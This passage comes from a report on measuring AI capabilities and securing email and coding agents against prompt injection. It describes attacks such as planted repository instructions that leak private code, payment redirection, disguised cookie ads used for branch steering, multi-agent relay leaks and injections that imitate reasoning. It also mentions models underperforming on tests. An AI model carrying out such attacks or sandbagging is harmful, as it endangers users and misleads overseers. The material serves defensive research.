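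Even the lower bound depends on correct scoring. An early version of a program by Riegler and colleagues reported that their system had found every flaw in a test application, but the program had read the answers from comments in the code. The score also applies to the whole system. Their corrected pipeline found all nine planted flaws with a very small language model, but without the hand-built parts, the model triggered none of them and correctly pointed to only two suspicious lines. The nine flaws are therefore a lower bound on what the pipeline can find, mostly through conventional software analysis, and not on what the model can find alone.

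Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and they often treat a low score as an upper limit on its capabilities. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly because its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design or training in ways that affect risk.

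Some conditions make it more reasonable to treat a score as the upper limit of a model's ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that evaluators set a "rule out" threshold before they run the test. Failure on a very easy test can then count as strong evidence that the model lacks the harder ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) also asks for a large margin, because somebody may build a better scaffold after release. GPT-2, from 2019, is so far from dangerous that hardly any scaffold would change that.

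AISI's results suggest how large the margin may have to be. A developer who measured a two-hour horizon on hacking tasks and allowed for a threefold error would have assumed a ceiling of six hours, but a larger token budget alone raised the estimate to 14 hours. The conditions are even harder to meet for a model with public weights, since the developer can't withdraw it or stop others from fine-tuning it. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, because it recognises the test or because someone trained it to hide an ability.

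### When to stop

The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that testers can always improve a model's performance further, which leaves "no clear boundary" for when testing is enough. A cautious team could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the researchers think this would probably waste work that could improve safety in other ways. They leave open how much effort is enough.

One practical signal is a score that has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

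growth = [score(full budget) − score(half budget)]/log10(2).

Growth is measured as the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens, and is considered weak if it is below 1. If doubling the budget raises a score from 60% to 60.5%, growth is about 1.7, so a larger budget may still raise the score. By this measure, all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

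A flat curve can still mislead if the model isn't really trying. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model wouldn't engage with the problem because it thought progress was impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, it rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. With further encouragement and about a billion output tokens, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack remains completely impractical, but testers who had stopped when the model first refused to try would have recorded no ability.

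Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure should fall as the budget grows, then rise once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway, and AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. This is a sensible guide to what an attack costs but a weaker guide to what is possible. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes 40 million tokens at the small budget and about 167 million at the large one. The rule selects the small budget, even if the model can never solve some of the tasks within it.

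Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability scores as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. For the email assistant's model, a supplier might report the success rate on a named set of hacking tasks, with five attempts of 50 million tokens each, a command line and no fine-tuning. A buyer could then see that nobody had tried fine-tuning. Publishing the conditions doesn't solve the stopping problem, but it gives the next tester a starting point.

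Academic papers rarely give this much detail. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts it checked on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether the mode was on. It also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could easily mistake the failure of one old model with its reasoning switched off for a limit on what AI can do.

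### HAWK and the tests that existed before it

Better elicitation can correct an underestimate of an ability only if someone has decided to test for it. An ability missing from the list gets no score, and a larger token budget will not reveal the omission.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Signature schemes let a computer check who sent a message or runs a website. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

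HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry of HAWK's lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether anyone could. The model found such a symmetry, although one of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

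Researchers had tested language models on codes before, but mostly on problems much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a scheme that experts consider sound. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) asked models to decipher texts in Morse code, the Caesar cipher and other classical systems, along with RSA and AES. Other tests used puzzles in which the organisers had planted a weakness.

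*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of leading models on attacks of this kind. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and announced it together with the HAWK attack. So there seems to have been no systematic public test of this ability before the model used it, and Anthropic doesn't mention an earlier internal one.

Researchers' lists included "code-breaking", but the tests under that name measured something else. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which divides the abilities of language models into 91 subskills, describes the general problem that a field can look well covered even when most studies test a single subskill.

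Testers in 2025 can't fairly be blamed for missing an ability that models may not have had yet. Anthropic says that a year earlier, models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. A proper test might have given a low score that was correct at the time but out of date within months. METR (2024) had warned that access to each new generation of models would probably reveal many novel risks.

Once researchers had a suitable test, however, they found the ability in several models. Fluri and colleagues gave five models 191 schemes to attack, including 49 with known practical breaks. GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, broke 32 of those 49, the fewest of the five. Some of these successes may come from memory of published attacks, so the researchers read the records of the attempts and found that the models had often found attacks that differed from the published ones. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5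 independently found an apparently new way to recover the full key of a scheme called SpoC.

The HAWK attack also didn't require a wholly new kind of skill. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had to read the literature, reason about lattices, write code and keep working for days. A tester could have listed each of these abilities without predicting what the model could do by combining them.

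Some abilities are also hard to score even when they are on the list. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weakened version of the scheme. The AES attack needs about 2^89 operations, which is too many to run, and two of Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. CryptanalysisBench therefore scores only attacks that a computer can carry out. Tests with automatic scoring will tend to miss abilities whose results take experts a month to check.

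For an email assistant, the threat model and the computing time it will spend on a single email limit which abilities matter. A stranger who sends one message can't normally get 60 hours of work from a team of agents, so the assistant's supplier doesn't necessarily have to worry about lattices.

### Models that propose the tests

If people fail to think of an ability, a model might. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The system starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and repeats a loop:

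1. The scientist reads a random sample of tasks from the archive.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program with instructions and a way to score the answers.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

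With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, at about 10 cents per task. The model solved a new riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on very difficult tasks.

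This is an inexpensive way to find abilities that a team might not think to test, but it didn't close the list. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new by its own standard. If that rate had continued, another 5,000 rounds would have added about 1,000 tasks. The 20% isn't a Good-Turing estimate, because each proposal depends on what the scientist has just read from the archive.

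The scientist's own limits also affect the results. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks, and they regard this as a stable signature of the model, but it could equally mean that every run misses the same kinds of tasks. One of their examples of surprisingly good spatial reasoning is also doubtful. GPT-4o's answer describes a pyramid that is 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total, which makes sense only if the pyramid stands on a block that the answer never mentions.

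The tasks are also short, and the scientist needs a way to score them. This loop would be unlikely to reveal an ability that appears only after days of work, like the one behind the HAWK attack. A stronger scientist with a much larger budget might find more, but each task would then cost more than 10 cents.

### Inner and outer bounds

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much testers still don't know. Suppose testers list ten kinds of email and three actions the assistant can take: search, save a note or send a message. A policy gives the probability of each action for each kind of email. With a fixed budget, the assistant can carry out only some policies.

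The inner bound contains the policies that testers have got the assistant to carry out, and mixtures of them. The outer bound contains every policy that the tests haven't ruled out. The truth lies between the two:

inner bound ⊆ what the assistant can do ⊆ outer bound.

Testers can stop when the distance between the bounds falls below a chosen limit δ. Liu proves that they can then predict the assistant's best possible result on any other task with the same emails and actions, with an uncertainty of at most

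L × √a × δ,

where L is the largest possible loss and a is the number of actions. With L = 1, a = 3 and δ = 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.17. This is more informative than a single score, because it gives a ceiling as well as a floor.

The number of tests can be enormous, however. With n kinds of email, Liu's guarantee allows for up to

(1 + 8R/δ)^(n(a − 1)) tests, where R = √(n(1 − 1/a)).

For the ten kinds of email and three actions, this comes to about 10^46. Fewer may be enough, but Liu also proves a worst-case minimum, which in this example grows by a factor of about 720 when a small δ is halved.

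The outer bound has a more basic problem. To rule out a policy, testers must know that they have come within a certain distance of the best the assistant can do on each test, and elicitation can't establish this. If they used a poor prompt, the outer bound could exclude something the assistant can do, and the measured gap would look reassuringly small.

Liu also considers open-ended use, where the situations don't form a short list. If testers can examine only m situations, the worst-case error that remains is

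½ × (1 − share of use covered by the m most common situations).

If 1,000 situations cover 90% of use, the error is 5%. If no situation ever recurs exactly, the error stays at 50% after any finite number of tests, the same as with no tests. This worst case assumes that behaviour in one situation reveals nothing about behaviour in another, which is too pessimistic for language models. But testers who reject the assumption have to say how well results on one email predict behaviour on the next.

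The bounds also apply only to the emails and actions on the list. If the developer gives the assistant a fourth action, such as running code, the testers have to measure both bounds again.

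## Whether restricting an agent's actions makes the list finite

Developers choose which actions an assistant can take, even though nobody knows everything its model can do. Some engineers therefore list the possible effects of those actions, since they accept that nobody can list the inputs or the abilities. If ordinary software outside the model checks every action before it happens, a stranger who emails the assistant can achieve only what that software allows, whatever the email says.

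### Least privilege

Restricting an agent's actions applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, each part of a system has only the rights it needs to do its job.

It is hard to limit a general-purpose agent to the actions it needs because its job keeps changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository got an agent to copy its user's private code into public view. A token limited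 to reading one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write.

The assistant could ask the user for each extra permission, but a determined attacker can probably still get approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests.

Permission to use a tool can also be too broad. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a banking task in which the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment. An attacker uses text in the notice to tell the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools can't allow one and block the other.

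Sharma and colleagues measured this problem on AgentDojo. They tested each defence with tool calls that the task didn't need, weighting each call from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A list of permitted tool names allowed 35.5% of these calls by weight and would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the exact arguments allowed 0.2% by weight and would have allowed one attack. But the researchers wrote the second list from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real defence has to work out the right arguments from the user's request.

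### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, shorten the agent's menu of tools at every step. Somebody first describes each tool: what must be true before it runs, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation a risky tool requires. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. The software then repeats these steps:

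1. It finds the cheapest route from the current state to the goal, where

   cost = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. A larger λ makes the software accept a longer route to avoid a risky tool. The software then takes the tools that the agent could use next on the route it has chosen, and hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks the required authorisation. If no tool is left, it offers the least risky one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a request for the user to confirm the recipient. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

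No injection can make the agent call a tool that is hidden from it, as long as the platform rejects calls to hidden tools, the risk labels are correct, and outside text can never grant authorisation.

Iyer and Suresh Babu define the attack surface at each step as the number of visible tools with medium or high risk. Their second measure is the sum of those tools' risk values. They tested three menus on 100 tools, with an agent that follows every injection it can carry out.

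| Menu | Visible risky tools per step | Weighted by severity | Injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 95 | 100% |
| Tools useful for the next step, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The full method | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

The first row implies 23 high-risk tools and three medium-risk ones, since 23 × 4 + 3 = 95. The agent completed every ordinary task with all three menus. The last two rows have almost the same count, yet a quarter of the injections worked with one menu and none worked with the other. A low count therefore doesn't reliably indicate safety if a dangerous tool appears at the wrong moment.

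Seven real language models also made no forbidden calls under the full method, which is expected when the tool is missing. However, the researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and injections themselves. When they let injections forge an authorisation, the injections' success rate went back up to 25%. Some authorisations are also weak. In the benchmark, for example, reading an email is enough to authorise deleting it. The method doesn't check arguments either, so once the agent is allowed to send a reply, an injection can still try to change the reply's content.

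### Tracking where data came from

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a system that checks the arguments too. Just before each tool call, it goes through five steps:

1. It freezes the call so that nothing can change during the check.
2. It traces each argument to its source, such as the user's request, an email or an earlier tool reply. This is provenance tracking.
3. It looks for paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, and for the cheapest way to cut them. Usually that means blocking the call.
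4. It works out the call's effects, such as sending a certain text to a certain address, and checks each one against permissions derived only from the user's request. Nothing the model writes can widen these permissions.
5. It blocks, changes or runs the call and records the result for later checks.

The strict version of PACE blocks every recorded path from protected data to a harmful effect and allows only effects that the user's request authorises. This depends on tools declaring all their effects, data labels being complete, and every call passing through the check. PACE's tracing can miss data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

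The experiments used a looser version, in which step 4 can approve and restore a call that step 3 blocked. A separate test of each step suggests why. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, step 3 alone cut the attack success rate per case from 37.4% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. A reply to an email normally uses an address from that email, so a ban on all untrusted influence would block most replies. Step 4 alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of the tasks. This supports the case for listing effects, because checking effects stopped as many attacks as tracing did and let the agent complete far more tasks.

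On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the worst type of attack succeeded in 48% to 100% of cases against three undefended models. With PACE, it succeeded in 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of cases, and the share of tasks the models completed fell by at most three percentage points. On another benchmark, however, 30.8% of attacks still worked against an OpenAI model, and on a small sample from a third, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against the defended one, but with so few cases, the true rate against the defended agent could still be as high as about 11%.

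### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, never lets the model that plans read untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that names every tool call and every branch.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables whose contents the planner never sees.
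3. When the program needs to understand some text, for example to find Bob's address in a message, a second model reads it and returns a value. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can change a value or decide which existing branch runs, but it can't add a step. If the program only searches the mailbox and summarises the results, no email can make it send anything. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The policies guard against a legitimate step receiving a harmful value, such as a stranger's address.

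The planner has to write the program before seeing what the data looks like, which makes the agent less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL without policies lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without policies, using two models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed about 69% of the tasks without policies and 37.5% with them. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. The policies cut task completion by nearly half but had few successful attacks to prevent in this test, though they would have more if attackers concentrated on changing values.

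Measurements of CaMeL's security also disagree. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and found that CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. When Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with PACE, the most effective type of attack on CaMeL succeeded in 0.3% of cases with one model, but in 28% and 36% with the other two. A worst case should exceed an average, but hardly by this much, so the results may also depend on how each team connected CaMeL to the benchmark.

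Another advantage of the planner's program is that software can check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a machine with finitely many states and test every path through it against their rules. One rule forbids sending direct messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. It would reject a plan to look up Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him, even if the address was correct. To keep the number of states finite, they treat each loop as a free choice between continuing and stopping, so the check can also reject other safe plans.

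Sharma and colleagues compared CaMeL with four other defences. Progent and AC4A have a model write permissions for each task, while Permission Assistant and the Auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code have a model judge each call. Sonnet 5 made the decisions in every case.

| Defence | Unneeded privilege left open, weighted by harm | Attacks it would allow | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
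|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 |

The first four are too close in the second column to rank, but they reduce usefulness by very different amounts, so tighter permissions alone don't explain the loss. All five leave at least 40 times as much open as the list with exact arguments.

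### A finite list for the email assistant

The supplier of the email assistant could combine these ideas in a checking program that permits only the following actions.

| Action | What the checking program allows |
|---|---|
| Search and read mail and the calendar | Any query, without changing anything |
| Search the web and open results | Queries and choices of page that depend only on the user's request |
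| Save a note | Text with a label that records its sources |
| Show an answer | Plain text, with no links or outside images |
| Send a message | Only to addresses that the user typed or approved on a separate screen |

The assistant has no tool for deleting mail, changing settings, making payments or running code. The supplier can then claim that, whatever text the assistant reads, it never deletes a message and sends mail only to addresses the user typed or approved. This is a stronger claim than any in the earlier examples.

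This claim covers every email, web page and stored note, including untested ones, because it rests on a comparison in ordinary code. The comparison sorts every possible recipient into two classes, much as the length check sorts inputs to the 512-character field. The undecidability of general rulebooks doesn't prevent this, since the program only has to examine one proposed action at a time. The claim assumes that every message goes through the checking program and that users read the approval screen, which the 93% figure makes doubtful.

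The list is finite in its kinds of action and its recipients, but not in any useful sense in its messages. Several harms on the stranger's list of aims, and some others, therefore remain:

- **A false summary.** An email can persuade the model to report that a meeting has moved, or to leave out an urgent invoice. Reading and answering are both permitted.
- **A harmful message to a permitted address.** The assistant might tell the user's accountant to pay a fraudulent bill. A tag on who may read each value could keep private data out of the message, but it can't tell whether the message is true.
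- **A false trigger.** If the user says to inform the team when a client cancels, a forged cancellation sets off a step that the user really did authorise.
- **A request to obey a document.** Garby and colleagues built their own agent, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking can only forbid all such requests or allow them.

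The tool count does not measure the first of these harms. By Iyer and Suresh Babu's risk levels, sending is high-risk and saving a note would probably be medium-risk, so the assistant scores 2 by number of tools and 5 by severity. When the user only wants a summary, the software can hide both tools and reduce both scores to zero, but the summary can still be false.

### Harm done by the answer

A chatbot without tools also scores zero, but it can still write a fraud letter or explain how to make a poison. Here the user is the attacker, and the chatbot's only action is displaying text, which the developer can't remove.

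PACE checks the final answer as one of the agent's effects, and it can block an answer that contains a tracked secret. But it has no source to trace for dangerous knowledge the model learned in training. Preventing this kind of harm requires judging what the text means, so a developer needs refusal training and filters that nobody can verify for every input. Anyone who makes a claim about the assistant's actions should therefore state that it doesn't cover misuse through the chat box.

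### Clicks and commands

The list of effects also depends on tools with a narrow, fixed meaning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast a tool for sending email, whose effect is clear from its arguments, with a click at a point on the screen. The same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there, so a policy that checks only the coordinates can't distinguish between these effects.

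Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner must prepare for screens it will never see, so its programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo. The researchers say the design keeps up to 57% of the leading models' performance. That figure allows five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the same setup succeeded in only 28% of tasks.

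More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Many plans include a step to close a cookie notice, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it, an action the planner had authorised, and went to the attacker's site. This is branch steering, the on-screen version of the forged cancellation. Two extra checks, one on the page's code and one by a second model, did not reliably stop it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a later defence, COBRA, blocked every attack in its own tests, and that 174 of 199 attacks succeeded when the protection relevant to each was switched off.

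A command line is an even broader tool. It counts as one high-risk tool with a weight of 4, far below the 95 for the benchmark's full menu, although it may be able to do everything on that menu and more. Howard's warning about routing many functions through one counted point also applies here.

Engineers can respond by making the list at a lower level. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's authority by the pairs of operation and resource it can reach, such as "write to this repository", rather than by its tools. An agent in a sealed environment with one folder and no network connection has a short list of such pairs, whatever commands it runs. But many people give an agent a browser or a command line because they don't know in advance what it will need to reach.

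### Flaws in the enforcing software

The guarantees also depend on the checking software, which can have flaws. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email it to an attacker.

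Another flaw is that the system lets the planner try again after a policy blocks a program, and whether a block occurs can depend on a secret. One block reveals one bit of the secret, but an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover all of it.

Garby and colleagues responded by writing an interpreter and using the proof checker Lean to prove that it tracks data correctly. With one model, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with policies. The proof rules out tracking mistakes like these, but developers must still label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The planner can also mark untrusted data as trusted, which is how the two successful attacks worked.

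Connecting agents can break a security guarantee that each agent upholds on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the records as data, but then pasted them into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. When the agents instead passed data through a separate channel that the receiving planner couldn't read, no attack in the researchers' tests succeeded.

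Many agents that people run on their own computers have no such separation. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw, in which the component that checks permissions runs with the same access to the machine as the components that read messages and load new skills. An attacker who finds an ordinary programming error in any of these components could bypass the permission check without manipulating the model. For the email assistant, the list of entry points therefore has to include the checking program, its approval screen and the file where it stores approved addresses.

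## What each method does about attacks and harms nobody foresaw

A supplier might leave the checking program off its list of entry points, and a stranger might then use that program to get private mail forwarded. In that case, the supplier has named the harm and tested for it but has not foreseen the route. Attackers can also cause a harm that nobody has named. If every test of the email assistant looks for forwarded mail, the tests will miss a message that makes the assistant hide an invoice, even if that message arrives by the most ordinary route.

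Testers are much more likely to catch a new attack that causes a known harm than a harm nobody foresaw. A test that checks whether private mail was forwarded to a stranger will detect the forwarding whatever attack caused it, but it won't detect that an invoice is missing from a summary.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, looked for new routes to named harms on a large scale. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests. Designers of such defences usually test with fixed sets of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs that have little computing time. Nasr and colleagues instead chose, for each defence, the adaptive attacks that seemed most likely to break it. They had four kinds:

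- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal numbers to choose tokens that make the wanted answer more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts.
- **Search** uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to score the results, and keeps the most promising.
- **Human attacks** came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

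Attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12 defences. Eight of the 12 were tested against the search on AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries per case. The search succeeded in 96% of cases against one of these, a retrained model called MetaSecAlign. For the other seven, the table compares the search with a static attack, a standard template that comes with the benchmark, on two models.

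| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | A second model screens the text | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
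| PIGuard | A second model screens the text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | A second model screens the text | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | A second model screens the text | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template failed against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defence, but the search broke the undefended model in three-quarters of the cases. Someone who tested only with the template could have concluded that any defence worked.

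The 90% figure depends a good deal on the model, though. On GPT-5 Mini, the search never got above 81%, and Spotlighting and PIGuard held it to about half. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try one. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%.

Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacking model had information about how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. Without that information, the search succeeded in 76% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B. With it, the attacking model soon wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

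The search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises such as fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was missing from the literature or the internet, though they looked only "at a glance" and may have missed one. A list of techniques from 2025 would probably have included nearly everything that broke these defences. The designers had the right categories but tested too few examples from each.

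Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. Everyone who entered, counted as a group, succeeded in all 29, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so the people's lead was smaller than it looked. By July 2026, OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, had overtaken human contestants at writing injections for scenarios that somebody else had set.

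Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted data, because even new attack techniques would have failed against them in most of the scenarios. They also note that such systems suit only some tasks.

### A contest against 13 models

The scenarios in which GPT-Red outperformed people came from a larger contest in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

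Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so readers need to know which rate a contest reports.

The number of successful attacks grew in step with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. We can infer little from this about how many *kinds* of attack remain, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a successful attack again if one word had changed. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that participants reused what worked.

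Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real stranger would know less. But this extra information doesn't make the results an upper bound if a more skilful attacker exists, and GPT-Red later turned out to be more skilful than the participants.

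### Keeping attacks out of training

A developer can simulate unforeseen attacks by keeping some attacks out of training and using them only for testing. Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6, which was trained on attacks written by GPT-Red. Their tests for injections through outside content differ in what was kept out of training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | What was not new | Result |
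|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | More effective attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | See next row but one |
| One dataset from each area, such as web search | Tasks and scenarios | The attacker and the area | See next row |
| All agentic coding tasks | The whole area | The attacker | Across these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks |
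| A repeat of the 2025 contest, with GPT-Red attacking | The scenarios | The attacker | Attack success rate per attempt below 4% |
| Recorded attacks by people in the 2025 contest | The attackers | Attacks written for older models | No real successes |

The first three results look much worse than the last two mainly because of how Wallace and colleagues chose the attacks. For the first three, they used reserved attacks that had already succeeded against other models, whereas GPT-Red had to start from scratch in the repeated contest. An attack in a stranger's email would therefore work less than half the time. Some test cases were also ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so no model could have got them all right.

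No row covers a new attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. In the repeated contest, the attacker could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had been trained to resist that same attacker. The human attacks came from different attackers, but they were recorded and so could not adapt, and *The Attacker Moves Second* is largely a warning about tests that use recorded attacks. The figure below 4% is good evidence that the training carried over to new scenarios, but weaker evidence about how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker that works differently.

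Late in its training, GPT-Red found that it could attack models with text that imitates their private reasoning. This technique better shows the effect of an unforeseen attack. GPT-5.1 had substantial training in putting the developer's instructions first, but not against strong automated attackers, and it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks in a test of instructions typed into a chat. That result shows how exposed a carefully trained model can be to a new technique, although OpenAI had picked these attacks to be difficult. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but the technique was known by then, so this figure shows how well training can defend against a technique after somebody has found it.

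### How different a held-out attack has to be

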